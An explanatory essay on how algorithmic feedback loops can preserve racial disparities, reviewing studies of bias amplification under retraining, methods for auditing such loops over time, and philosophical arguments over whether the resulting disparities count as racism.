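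Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, simulated a full feedback loop with four sets of pictures. One set contained handwritten digits and another contained house numbers, both coloured to create artificial groups. The other two contained faces. In one set of experiments, each classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) learned from the labels its predecessor had assigned. Over 40 generations, accuracy on the digits and house numbers fell by 10 to 15 per cent. For the house numbers, the gap in how often each group got the favourable label grew by about 20 percentage points.

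In another set of experiments, Wyllie and colleagues also trained chains of picture generators. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the smaller gender group eventually fell to 0 per cent of the generated pictures. In FairFace, the only collection where they compared races, the pictures deteriorated badly but the balance between the groups held. Accuracy still differed widely by race, which they attributed partly to the first generator producing too few usable faces of people who were not white. The FairFace experiments therefore suggest aаpoor first generator at least as much as a feedback loop. The first classifier also identified gender correctly only 57 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, so later generations had little accuracy to lose.

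Wyllie and colleagues also tried to narrow the gaps during retraining by drawing each batch of training examples as evenly as possible from every combination of group and label. For classifiers, this reduced the gaps in three of the four collections, but not in FairFace, where some groups had too few examples.

Later work on text gives partial support. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) used a small language model and 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. In each of five rounds, the model wrote new biographies, either by continuing a real one from its opening words or by writing a new one after seeing three examples. The researchers then trained the model on these biographies, either continuing with the same model or going back to the original one in each round. After training, they tested whether the model could tell the professions of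 real men and women from their biographies. The table gives the gap between men and women, measured as the average squared difference across professions.

| Round | Same model, real openings | Same model, three examples | Original model each round, real openings | Original model each round, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
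| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap was wider after one round in all four columns, but the results of later rounds were less consistent. With the original model and real openings, the gap was about the same after five rounds as after one, so nearly all the widening came from the first round of synthetic text. In the second column, the gap returned almost to where it began, but by then the model's score on a general-knowledge test had dropped from 42 to 25 per cent, which is what guessing would give. A model that guesses tends to treat men and women alike. The last column is the best evidence for amplification, since the gap mostly kept growing while the model stayed as good as before at recognising professions.

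The changes in the first column also followed existing stereotypes. The model became relatively better at recognising nurses who were women and professors who were men. Proskurina and colleagues tested only gender, English biographies and one small model, and they warn that larger models may behave differently.

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) expected generated pictures to amplify bias in later models, but did not find this consistently. They replaced 20 to 100 per cent of a collection of nearly 2.8 million pictures with generated ones, and trained new models to match pictures to descriptions. Biases by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone grew in some tests and shrank in others. They suggest that the real pictures may already have had much the same biases as the generated ones. The generator also produced blurry faces,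 from which a model could learn little about anyone's ethnicity or age. The study covered only one round of replacement, so it is stronger evidence against consistent amplification after one round than after many generations of models.

Some of the disagreement may come from how a model selects its outputs. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), Taori and Hashimoto show that bias stays within limits if a model's outputs have the same proportions as its training data. Suppose 80 per cent of the nurses in the training data are women. A model that picks a woman 80 per cent of the time passes the same proportion on to the next model, while one that always gives the most likely answer makes every nurse a woman. In FRA's policing simulations, proportional allocation and naive Bayes differed in the same way.

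The outcome also depends on whether real data stay in the mixture. Wyllie and colleagues found that the decline was much slower when half the pictures were real. According to *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), several studies have shown that a model does not collapse completely if developers add synthetic data to the older data instead of replacing them. Models whose developers keep their old data should therefore decline less than the models in most of these experiments.

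Generative models may lose rare groups if developers filter synthetic data badly. A common safeguard is to keep only the generated examples that resemble real ones. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that this speeds up the loss of variety when the real examples are incomplete, as they may be at a single hospital or bank that cannot share its records. A hospital with few Black patients could discard realistic synthetic records of Black patients because they look unlike its real records. Qiao and colleagues reduced the problem by building a shared standard of comparison from several institutions, without any of them handing over its raw data.

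## How could an auditor detect a disparity kept up by a feedback loop?

An auditor can often find an error in one period's records, but usually needs evidence from several periods to show that a feedback loop preserves it. A snapshot audit tests a system's decisions at one moment or over a short period. A longitudinal audit follows the system, its data and its outcomes across successive periods and retrainings.

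### A thousand patrols

Suppose a police force sends 1,000 patrols in a month, 620 to area A and 380 to area B, because area A has more recorded crime. A patrol in either area discovers a crime 10 per cent of the time, so the force records 62 new crimes in area A and 38 in area B. These counts are in the same proportion as the patrols, so they seem to justify the split.

An auditor who divides the crimes by the patrols gets the same rate in both areas. One month of records is enough if the force logged its patrols. Without the log, ten years of crime counts would show 62 per cent of crime in area A every year, which would look like strong evidence that area A was more dangerous. With this number of patrols, the true rates could still differ by nearly 4 percentage points, but a ratio of 62 to 38 between them would require a difference of almost 5.

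Comparing recorded crimes per patrol fails if officers search harder in one area. Suppose they stop two people on every patrol in area A and one in area B, and one stop in ten leads to a recorded crime. The force records 124 crimes in area A and 38 in area B, which is twice as many per patrol in area A. The auditor needs to divide by the number of stops instead, which gives the same rate in both areas. If officers in area A also search people more thoroughly at each stop, no count in the police files will correct for it, and the auditor needs a measure of crime that does not come from patrols, such as a survey of victims.

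Area A could also have more crime than area B but the same rate per patrol, if patrols deter crime or if several patrols in the same streets keep finding the same offences.

Even a correct calculation does not establish the cause of the disparity. A commander might have set the split by hand years ago and kept it fixed, in which case new records don't affect it and there is no loop.

### What a random sample can reveal

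Journalists used a random sample to test a model that chose which Swedish parents to investigate for mistakes in their claims for time off with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes data on investigations from 2017, of which the model had picked 5,082 and the Swedish Social Insurance Agency had drawn 1,047 at random. In the random cases, women made no more mistakes than men, but the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often. It selected people with a foreign background about 2.5 times as often as other people, out of proportion to their share of the mistakes.

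Among the cases the model picked, investigators found mistakes about 1.2 times as often when the parent had a foreign background. An auditor who had only those cases and calculated mistakes per investigation might have concluded that the agency investigated such parents too little. According to Computer Weekly, the agency has since suspended the model after Sweden's data protection authority intervened.

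The data could not show whether a feedback loop had contributed to the disparity. The answer depended partly on whether the agency had trained its models on random cases or on cases that earlier models had picked, and the agency refused to say which.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gave researchers much better access. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not know anyone's race. They mainly studied the 2014 tax year but found similar results for other years between 2010 and 2018. A chart of those years would show a large, lasting gap like one a feedback loop would produce.

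But the main cause they identified was a policy decision to look for wrongly claimed tax credits instead of all unpaid tax. They used nearly 72,000 tax audits of randomly chosen people to simulate other ways of selecting returns, and found that this decision accounted for much of the disparity among people who claimed a credit for low-paid workers. If the IRS had looked for the largest total of unpaid tax, it would have audited Black claimants at a lower rate than other claimants. This does not rule out a loop in the rest of the disparity, but it shows how much an auditor can learn from a random sample without following anyone over time.

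### The records a longitudinal audit needs

Most audits examine a single episode, such as one job search or one credit application, as *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out. A loop may have no visible effect until an organisation has used its model for some time, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026).

The auditor should first check whether the organisation retrains its model. In *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (2023), researchers mapped how the results of diagnostic algorithms might feed back into their training, but came to see the map as "optimistic at best". They doubted that developers meaningfully assess how their algorithms perform in use. If nobody retrains a model, its results cannot feed back into its training, though its decisions may still change people's files.

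If the organisation retrains its model, the auditor needs every version and the data used to train it. Each training record should show whether it exists because of one of the system's own decisions.

The organisation also has to keep records of the people it did not select. It has a file and a score for everyone when it makes its decisions, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* sets out, even if it later learns only some of the outcomes. An auditor who has these records and knows people's race can check demographic parity directly, because it does not depend on outcomes, as Valdrighi and colleagues note. Tests that do depend on outcomes can mislead when they cover only the people selected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research in which tests on approved borrowers systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair a lending algorithm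 was for all applicants. If chance played any part in a decision, the records should also include the probability of selection, which an auditor needs for inverse-probability weighting.

Many organisations do not record race, so an auditor may have to estimate it, as Elzayn and colleagues did from taxpayers' first names, surnames and neighbourhoods. Such estimates are often wrong for individuals, so the researchers calculated a lower and an upper limit for the disparity, and checked their assumptions on taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other government records. In a longitudinal audit, the accuracy of the estimates may also change over time. If neighbourhoods become less segregated, addresses predict race less accurately, and a disparity may seem to shrink when it has not.

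The auditor also needs outcomes that the system did not influence. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, explain that the IRS's random audits check a tax return almost line by line, while its ordinary audits look at particular issues. The two kinds can therefore find different amounts of unpaid tax on the same return. Investigators in other systems may also find more when they know that a model has flagged a case and look harder because of it.

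The IRS has also maintained a random sample for years, picking about 15,000 returns a year for random audits. These made up around 2 per cent of its audits for 2014. According to Henderson and colleagues, the IRS trains one of its main risk models only on these random audits, not on audits the model helped to select. Pagan and colleagues note that there is no model loop if new data enter the training set regardless of the decision. The IRS model could still affect its later training data by changing how taxpayers behave, but it does not affect which taxpayers' returns are included.

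An auditor should check each stage of the process as well as the final result. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) used operational data collected over time to audit a partly automated recruitment system at Barcelona's public employment agency. It found that overall equality could coexist with substantial disparities between stages, groups and sectors of employment.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for these records. In an experiment in *Data Feedback Loops*, researchers retrained an image classifier 90 times on a growing set of pictures, some of which it had labelled itself. Its bias towards labelling pictures as dogs grew, and grew faster when the classifier supplied more of the labels. Average accuracy still improved, because the training set had become ten times as large.

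### Retraining two copies of the model

To identify a model loop, an auditor can retrain two copies of the same model. The auditor trains the ordinary copy on the organisation's usual records, which the system has influenced, and the comparison copy on records that the system has not influenced, such as a random sample. The auditor uses the same method and the same number of records from the same period for both copies, because those choices can change a disparity on their own, as Bilionis and colleagues found with models for diabetes patients. The auditor then tests both copies on the same fresh cases, and repeats the procedure at every retraining. The organisation uses only the ordinary copy for real decisions.

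In the patrol example, suppose the force starts with 62 records from area A and 38 from area B, and both copies add 100 records a month. The ordinary copy learns from patrols it directed, while the comparison copy learns from patrols the force assigned by coin toss.

| Months of new data | Ordinary copy: share of patrols for area A | Comparison copy: share of patrols for area A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
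| 0 | 62% | 62% | 0 points |
| 1 | 62% | 56% | 6 points |
| 2 | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| 3 | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| 9 | 62% | 51% | 11 points |

An auditor who followed only the deployed model would see no change. The comparison copy shows that the disparity would have nearly disappeared if the system's decisions had not determined which data it received.

If the disparity lasts in both copies, it probably comes from something they share, such as biased labels or a real difference between the groups. If it grows in both, the population may have changed, or the organisation may be discarding its older records.

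Kozodoi and colleagues made a similar comparison in their simulation of lending, though not between racial groups.

A random sample is not enough to detect the loop if the system's decisions change people as well as records. Suppose a lender refuses a family this year, the refusal leaves the family poorer, and the lender then gives it a loan next year as part of a random sample. The family's risk of default already reflects the earlier refusal, so both copies of the model will learn that effect.

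Avoiding this requires records of people whom the system has not affected. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022), Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues propose that hospitals set aside a random group of patients, called a holdout set, whose care a risk score does not guide. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so a hospital that retrained the score on these women's records could dangerously underestimate the risk for similar future patients. The hospital would instead retrain on the records of women in the holdout set, who would get the usual care without a score.

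The hospital has to create this group deliberately. It cannot use women who had a score but got no aspirin, because the score influenced who got aspirin.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues draw a new holdout set for each update. To measure harm that builds up over years, an auditor would need to keep the same people outside the system through several updates, which is harder to arrange and to justify.

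### Adding noise to predictions

An auditor can also test a live system by slightly changing its predictions at random, a method that Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed for a search engine. The organisation adds a small random number to each prediction before acting on it. If the next prediction about the same case tends to move with that number, the system has feedback, because nothing else connects the two. In the simplest version,

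next prediction = what it would otherwise have been + β × random number

where β measures the strength of the feedback. The auditor does not need to know how the feedback happens, which is useful when many models affect one another.

Wager and colleagues tried the method on about 50,000 records from the search engine's logs, to which they had added simulated feedback, and recovered its approximate shape. But the estimate becomes much less precise in small groups. Its standard error is roughly

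s / (σ√n)

where n is the number of cases, σ is the standard deviation of the random numbers, and s is how much the next predictions vary for other reasons. With s = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the standard error is 0.016 for 100,000 people and 0.16 for 1,000. To find out whether feedback is stronger for Black borrowers than for white borrowers, an auditor would have to estimate β for each group, and in a group of 1,000 could reliably detect only values above about 0.3.

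The method also assumes that the model stays the same. If a lender retrains its model, one borrower's record can change the predictions for everyone else, and following each borrower separately will not detect that.

### More periods, same bias

Following a system for longer does not always make an audit more reliable. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) examines audits that compare an updated model's predictions with those of the original, "frozen" version on the same new cases. In each period, the auditor measures the size of the gap between two groups under each model, regardless of which group does better, and subtracts the frozen model's gap from the updated model's.

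In one of their examples, the frozen model identifies 50 per cent of the true cases in both groups. The updated model identifies 50 per cent in one group and 55 per cent in the other, so updating has created a gap of 5 percentage points. In each period, the auditor has a sample of 500 true cases from one group and 2,000 from the other. Because of chance, the frozen model will almost never identify exactly the same share of cases in both samples. The auditor ignores the direction of the difference, so these chance differences do not cancel out, and the frozen model appears to have an average gap of about 2 points. The auditor therefore estimates that updating widened the gap by only about 3 points.

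Ten periods of data give the same average estimate of 3 points, with less than a third of the random variation, so the auditor becomes more confident in the wrong number. Recording which group does better in each period would avoid this bias, although gaps in opposite directions could then cancel out over time.

Many audits may also be inconclusive. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits with 1,250 cases per period and checked whether each could show a change in the gap relative to a margin of half a percentage point. With one common method of calculating uncertainty, 78 audits reached a correct conclusion, 3 reached a wrong one, and the rest were inconclusive. Another method, which used the same data and gave intervals of the same width, led to 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones. Of the wrong ones, 13 reported that the gap had shrunk when it had not.

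Ceross and Zhu also warn that a gap can shrink because the model gets worse for the group it used to serve better, so an auditor should report each group's results as well as the gap. Comparing an updated model with a frozen one shows the effect of updating, but not whether a feedback loop was responsible. Establishing that requires further assumptions about how the model's decisions affected later outcomes, or data from people those decisions did not affect.

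A changing population is less of a problem when the data being compared come from the same period. A recession, for example, would raise defaults in the data for both the ordinary copy and the comparison copy, so it should affect the difference between them less than it affects either copy alone. But a random sample from before the recession would be a poor match for ordinary records from after it.

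### Simulation before deployment

Developers can look for possible loops before deploying a system. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates a decision system together with the people it affects. The developer chooses a measure of unfairness, lists possible designs, and describes how people might respond, for example how many credit-score points a borrower loses after a default. FairSense simulates many combinations of designs and responses over time, repeating each one to allow for chance. It then uses regression to estimate which of these factors affect unfairness most.

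In the policing example, unfairness meant how unevenly a program like PredPol over-policed different districts. It rose from an average of 0.7 per cent to 21.5 per cent by the end of the simulations. The share of crimes that police discovered outside the predicted hot spots explained 69 per cent of the variation between combinations of choices, and unfairness grew less when that share was higher. A police force planning such a system would therefore have reason to measure this share. Simulating all 105 combinations took about 119 hours, but simulating a selected third of them gave the same ranking of the choices.

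FairSense is less suited to disparities that persist without growing, because both of its main measures subtract the initial unfairness. A system that began with a large racial gap and preserved it exactly would score zero. In the lending example, a lender that sought only profit seemed fairer over time than one that followed equal opportunity because its gap grew less, but that gap could still have been wider throughout.

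She and her colleagues did not check the simulations against real events, which they say would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable. They suggest monitoring the system after deployment and correcting the simulation when people don't respond as the developer assumed.

The iterated audit of Bohren and colleagues measures each link in a chain of decisions separately, so it could replace some of those assumptions with measurements. An auditor could do this at a lender by running thousands of invented files through archived models, without applying for any loans.

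Suppose a lender's model approves 50 per cent of white first-time borrowers and 30 per cent of equally reliable Black first-time borrowers, because it uses their addresses. The next version does not use addresses, but it approves 80 per cent of people who have had a loan and 40 per cent of those who have not. If everyone applies again, it will approve 60 per cent of the white applicants and 52 per cent of the Black applicants. An auditor who compared second-round applicants with identical files would find no disparity, but one who analysed both rounds together would find the gap of 8 percentage points.

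The auditor would still have to find out how a loan changes a real borrower's file and whether the lender's retraining changes the approval rates.

### Other systems and the ethics of random decisions

An applicant refused by one lender may go to another that uses the same credit score. If the first lender sets aside a holdout group, other lenders' decisions will still affect its members' credit files. Comparing the group with other applicants therefore measures only what the first lender's system adds, which may be small even if the lenders together sustain a large disparity. To measure their joint effect, an auditor would need several lenders either to hold out the same people or to introduce a change in some places before others.

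Random decisions also burden people who did not volunteer for an experiment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a holdout set can still be the more ethical choice, because only a small group is harmed by going without predictions, while a badly retrained model can harm everyone. Under their assumptions, the total harm from a well-chosen holdout set grows in proportion to the population to the two-thirds power, so a population eight times as large has only about four times the harm.

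That argument comes from medicine, where people broadly agree about the goal and researchers have established ways to protect participants. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) cautions that it becomes more complicated for social interventions. A lender that approves a few applicants at random gives them what they asked for, though a default could hurt them later. A tax agency that audits people at random burdens many who have done nothing wrong.

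An organisation can reduce this burden and still select some cases at random. Henderson and colleagues tested a method that selects risky tax returns more often but gives some lower-risk returns a known chance of selection, so that weighting can correct for the uneven selection. The method found about as much unpaid tax as the others they tested, though its estimates for the whole population varied more. They also found that adding even a small amount of purely random selection greatly reduced the bias of methods that otherwise chose the returns with the highest predicted risk.

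Some decisions cannot be deliberately randomised. No agency could place children in foster care at random to improve its data, for example. In such cases, an auditor may have to rely on chance already in the process, as Baron and colleagues did with the near-random assignment of investigators in Michigan.

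## Does the comparison fail because models have no institutional history?

The comparison with structural racism can hold even though a model has no institutional history of its own, because old records can keep a disparity going long after everyone has forgotten how it began. A stronger objection is that some people benefit from a racial hierarchy and may defend it, whereas a model gains nothing from its own results.

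### What "history" can mean

An organisation can carry its past forward in several ways:

- Records show what it decided before and what happened next, as in a file of old loans or arrests.
- Settings pass from one version of a system to the next, such as the numbers in last year's model or the cutoff for a loan.
- People keep up routines, remember old ways of working, protect their own interests and train their successors.

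Every learned model is built from past records, and those records can limit the outcomes of people who had no part in them. In 2020, British exam boards cancelled A-levels, the end-of-school exams that decide many university places, because of the pandemic. The boards used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers proposed, based partly on how earlier pupils at the same school had done. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), an article on algorithmic bias, accepts that some adjustment of this kind is reasonable if a school's teachers and grading habits seldom change. It objects that the algorithm tied pupils' grades too closely to their school's past record, when a grade is meant to reflect what one pupil has achieved.

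Some models also keep settings from earlier training. Proskurina and colleagues, for example, kept retraining the same language model instead of going back to the original. Those settings can affect decisions even after the old records are gone. Suppose the invented lender deletes its 20 loans to first-time borrowers but keeps the model, which represents their extra risk as a single number. The model's estimate of that risk is still 15 per cent, so the refusals continue.

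People in an organisation can pass on a practice whose origin they never knew, but a model has no people to do this. Ray and Purifoy (2019), in *The Colorblind Organization*, argue that organisations pass racialised practices from one administration to the next through seemingly race-neutral hiring, promotion and performance reviews. Ray (2019), in *Why So Many Organizations Stay White*, an article for managers, gives examples such as hiring for "fit", opening offices in largely white communities and setting rules about dress and grooming.

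In *Race and Gender* (2019), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru describes a similar inheritance in the technology industry. Gebru writes that IBM created an aptitude test that used logic puzzles and word games to find people with the supposed traits of a good programmer. Until recently, some companies still set such puzzles in job interviews. Google gave up its brain-teasers after its own studies found no connection with how well people later did the job. Interviewers could keep using such puzzles for years without any model, or any record of whether the puzzles worked.

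### People who gain from the hierarchy

The sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva gives the best reason to think the comparison fails. His *Rethinking Racism* (1997) describes "racialized social systems", societies that distribute economic, political and social rewards partly by race. Because the races receive different rewards, they develop different interests and struggle to change or preserve the racial order. He thinks powerful groups such as planters and colonisers first created racial categories for their own purposes. Once the categories existed, members of the dominant race outside the ruling class defended them too.

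Bonilla-Silva's account can explain how a racial hierarchy survives the loss of the rules that supported it. He argues that the end of slavery in the United States did not produce a society without races because the rest of the population was able to preserve some racial privilege. Legal segregation later gave way to practices that are mostly covert, avoid racial language and are part of how institutions normally operate. Black people's prospects in life remained significantly worse than white people's throughout these changes.

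A small change to McMillon's model shows how much this kind of defence could matter. If two gaps start at 1, and each keeps 0.8 of itself and gains 0.2 of the other in every period, neither shrinks. If a reform permanently cuts both links, the gaps fall to 0.11 after ten periods. But if the people who lost from the reform find new rules that restore the links after three periods, the gaps fall only to 0.51 and stay there, although someone who studied only the old rules would conclude that the reform had worked.

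Retraining a model can sometimes undo a reform, even though the model does not look for new ways to keep white applicants ahead. If a lender stops its model from using addresses, retraining will give more weight to other facts that correlate with address, as long as they help to predict default. People can have a similar effect without defending a hierarchy. *Against 'institutional racism'* (Matthew, 2022) reports that American laws forbidding employers to ask job applicants about criminal records seem to have widened racial disparities in employment, apparently because employers who could no longer see a record used race to guess who had one.

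Bonilla-Silva's theory is also hard to test. He writes that a race's interests can be detected from its practices, but if those practices are the only evidence of an interest, the interest explains little of the practices. A white family that moves to a suburb may want to preserve its racial advantage, or may just want a good school. Bonilla-Silva says such a choice has racial undertones and that people need not be conscious of a racial motive. That may be true, but it makes his explanation hard to distinguish from Roithmayr's, in which ordinary choices renew an advantage that nobody is trying to protect.

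His article gives less support to the objection about history than one might expect. He criticises scholars who treat racism as a remnant of slavery for overlooking what sustains it now, and he attributes its persistence to the present structure of society rather than "a long-distant past". On this view, a model differs from a racialised society because it has no interests, and its lack of a long history matters much less.

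### Organisations that do not follow their own rules

A second difference concerns the gap between a rule and what people do with it. *A Theory of Racialized Organizations* (Ray, 2019) argues that organisations are themselves racial structures. They increase or reduce what members of different races can do, make an unequal distribution of resources seem legitimate, and treat being white as a credential. They also often separate, or "decouple", their formal rules from their practice in ways that depend on race.

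The United Methodist Church, an American Protestant denomination, is an example. *Reproducing inequality in a formally anti-racist organization* (2022) reports that church policy forbids managers to consider race when they appoint clergy, but that managers did not follow the policy in practice. The study examines racial disparities in the clergy's pay, the quality of their posts and their advancement, which someone who read only the policy would have had no reason to expect.

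A model cannot decouple its rule from its practice in this way, because it applies the same formula to every file. An auditor can learn what it does by running files through it. But the people who use the model can still decouple the two. A loan officer may override it for applicants who seem a good "fit", and the clinicians in Toronto disagreed with about a third of the hospital alerts they saw. An audit of the formula would miss this, and so would a simulation that assumed everyone followed the model's advice.

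People can also reset a model or rerun it from the same starting point, but they can't rerun the last century of American housing policy with one law removed. A single model is usually part of only one or two feedback loops, while Reskin's race discrimination system spans many institutions. A lender can correct its estimates in a year while leaving the rest of that system unchanged.

### How records can take the place of memory

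Resetting a model does little good if the organisation then trains it on the same records. In the urn model of policing, where the officer is likely to go next depends only on the balls now in the urn. An urn with 60 red balls and 40 black ones behaves the same way whether that mix came from deliberate racism, a change in patrol routes or a clerical error.

Mathematical models of racial inequality also lack memory. In McMillon's equations, slavery or segregation affects the result only through the gap it left behind. If a lack of memory ruled out the comparison, it would also rule out much of the formal work on how racial inequality persists. That work may leave out something important. For example, McMillon's equations don't represent a homeowners' association writing a new covenant after a court strikes down the old one.

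The organisation's own conduct can also affect the records used to train a model. Gebru considers a model that predicts which applicants will succeed at a technology company. If the workplace is hostile to Black employees, fewer of them will succeed, and the model will learn to prefer other applicants. Those applicants do well in a workplace that favours them, and their success becomes new training data.

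This loop is harder to correct than the one in the urn. Suppose Black and white applicants are equally able, but because of the hostile workplace, 80 per cent of white employees succeed and only 60 per cent of Black employees do. If the company hired people at random to improve its data, it would find the same rates. The records would correctly describe what happens to people at that company, but a model trained on them would represent the effects of the company's treatment of its staff as differences between applicants.

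Gebru argues this but does not measure it. As with biased ratings by managers, there is a feedback loop only if the model affects the data. The loop is complete if the model reduces the number of Black employees and this makes the workplace more hostile or leaves fewer people in a position to change it. In that case the history that matters is the employer's, and it affects the model through the data even though no one wrote it into the formula.

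### Effects that outlast the system

An algorithm can also change what people do, and the change may remain after the algorithm is no longer used. Ehsan, Singh and colleagues studied this in *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022). They interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, where many pupils take British A-levels, about the 2020 grades.

The exam boards had asked teachers to grade every pupil and to rank the pupils in each subject without ties. The teachers did not know that the algorithm needed the ranking to work. Many schools also lacked the records of past work that the boards wanted, because Bangladeshi pupils often do most of their studying in the last two months before the exams. Schools improvised, and some students had to work through exam papers from the previous five to ten years.

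The boards published the algorithm's grades on 11 August, and protests followed around the world. Six days later, the boards withdrew those grades and promised that no student would receive a lower grade than the teachers had proposed. All 33 students' grades rose or stayed the same. But the teachers did not regrade anyone, and one said that "the ghost of the algorithm" was still there. All of them told the researchers that they would have graded differently if they had not had to rank their pupils.

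Harsh marking may have had a similar effect. Teachers in Bangladesh often mark practice exams harshly to make pupils work harder, and many assumed that the algorithm would raise the grades they proposed to compensate. Any low grade proposed for that reason would have become final when the boards removed the algorithm.

Ehsan and colleagues did not measure how many grades the ranking changed. They also explained their idea of an "imprint" to people before asking for some of these reflections, which could have influenced the answers. The algorithm ran once and nobody retrained it, so there was no feedback loop. Nor did they compare races. The study does show that withdrawing an algorithm does not necessarily restore the decisions people would have made without it.

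*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations abandon algorithms, found that in most cases where an algorithm had already been in use, its owner did not reconsider the harmful decisions the algorithm had helped to make. The exam boards were an exception. The software may also survive. In 2023 SoundThinking, which sells ResourceRouter, acquired technology from Geolitica, formerly PredPol, and continued to maintain versions of Geolitica's prediction algorithms.

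*AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed systems leave behind, suggests that staff may keep using a withdrawn system's categories and cutoffs as informal "best practices" and may repeat its justifications to avoid blame. If so, categories and cutoffs that began in a model have become part of the organisation's institutional memory, and deleting the model will not remove them. The paper offers this as an explanation and does not show how often it happens. One of its cases is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because the company could not reliably correct the tool's bias against women. Recruiters had consulted the tool's recommendations, and a reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018.

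### Whether to call it racism

Even if a feedback loop sustains a racial disparity, "racism" may not be the right word for it. The philosopher Jorge Garcia holds that racism is fundamentally ill will towards people because of their assigned race, or a race-based lack of concern for their welfare. On his account, an institution is racist when such attitudes infect its aims, rules or working assumptions. The invented lender would therefore not be racist, because its aim is to avoid defaults and it has no view of Black people.

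Garcia does allow that an institution can remain racist after the racists in it are gone. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Racism in the Heart* (2014), a set of lecture notes, quotes his example of officials who "continue, uncomprehendingly, to implement policies" that someone designed to disadvantage a racial group. A police force that trains a model on the records of openly racist policing looks somewhat like those officials, but nobody designed the model's rule to harm anyone. It is unclear whether ill will can infect an institution through its data as it can through its policies. If it can, two forces with identical urns and identical patrols may differ morally, and only one may count as racist, because its records began with racism and the other's with a clerical error.

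Other philosophers reject Garcia's starting point. Tommie Shelby argues that ill will without racist beliefs does not make someone a racist, and that people can take part in racial oppression without hating anyone. He defines racism as an ideology, a set of beliefs that makes the subordination or exploitation of a race seem legitimate. Mills (2003), in *"Heart" Attack*, also denies that racism requires ill will and prefers structural explanations. Garcia has since replied to Shelby. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue* containing his reply, one point in dispute is whether Garcia wrongly separates intentions from beliefs.

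A model has no beliefs either, but people's beliefs may keep them from questioning it. If officers regard a map of predicted crime as proof that Black neighbourhoods are naturally dangerous, they have less reason to ask how often anyone patrolled elsewhere. On Shelby's account, the racism would lie in that belief and what it justifies. Bonilla-Silva also uses "racism" only for ideology, and calls the wider set of racial relations and practices a "racial structure". In his terms, a feedback loop could be part of a racial structure without being racism.

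Haslanger, in *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, defines racism more broadly, as practices, attitudes, social meanings and material conditions that systematically reinforce one another. A decision system can easily be one of those practices. The definition also requires more than one loop, because a lender's cutoff has to interact with something else, such as residential segregation or beliefs about who deserves credit.

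Haslanger explains structural inequality with the example of a couple, Lisa and Larry, whom Matthew also discusses. They have equal jobs and pay, and neither is prejudiced about gender roles. When they have a child, only Lisa can take paid leave, so she becomes the main carer and later chooses more flexible work. Larry gains experience, earns more and ends up with more power in the relationship. Nobody's attitude caused this, although the leave rule treated mothers and fathers differently. The lender's rule is closer to a case with no discriminator, since its cutoff is the same for everyone.

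### The case against calling a disparity racist

Matthew thinks that many such cases are not racism. He uses Shelby's distinction between "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" institutional racism. An institution is intrinsically racist because of its aims, its rules or the way it applies them. It is extrinsically racist if a policy that does not mention race disproportionately harms a racial group that is already unfairly disadvantaged. Matthew counts the intrinsic kind, which includes slavery and apartheid, as racism, but argues against counting the extrinsic kind.

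He imagines a small asteroid that destroys a part of town where a disadvantaged racial group lives. The harm falls mainly on one race, but nobody would call it racism. He concludes that an unequal effect cannot be what makes an institution racist. He adds that people too often use "institutional racism" as a slogan instead of an explanation, and that some speakers use "structural racism" to mean the inequality it is supposed to explain.

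A feedback loop differs from an asteroid because it passes on an earlier disadvantage, whereas an asteroid would have struck the same place whatever had happened there before. Matthew answers this objection with the example of Sally, a girl who gets a poor education because of an injustice and then falls behind at a much better school with high standards. Her new school prolongs the effect of the injustice, but he doubts that it treats her unjustly by teaching and marking everyone to the same standard. By the same reasoning, a lender that applied one cutoff to accurate estimates might prolong the effect of an injustice without being racist.

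His argument is weaker when the estimates are wrong and the organisation could find out. Sally's school is right about her work, but the invented lender is mistaken about first-time borrowers and has arranged its lending so that it will never learn this. If the lender knew that the mistake fell mainly on Black applicants and would have corrected it for white ones, even Garcia's definition would apply. If it never checked, "negligent" seems a better description than "racist". Matthew himself agrees with Loury that a history of oppression creates a presumption of concern about present inequality, which would be reason enough to check.

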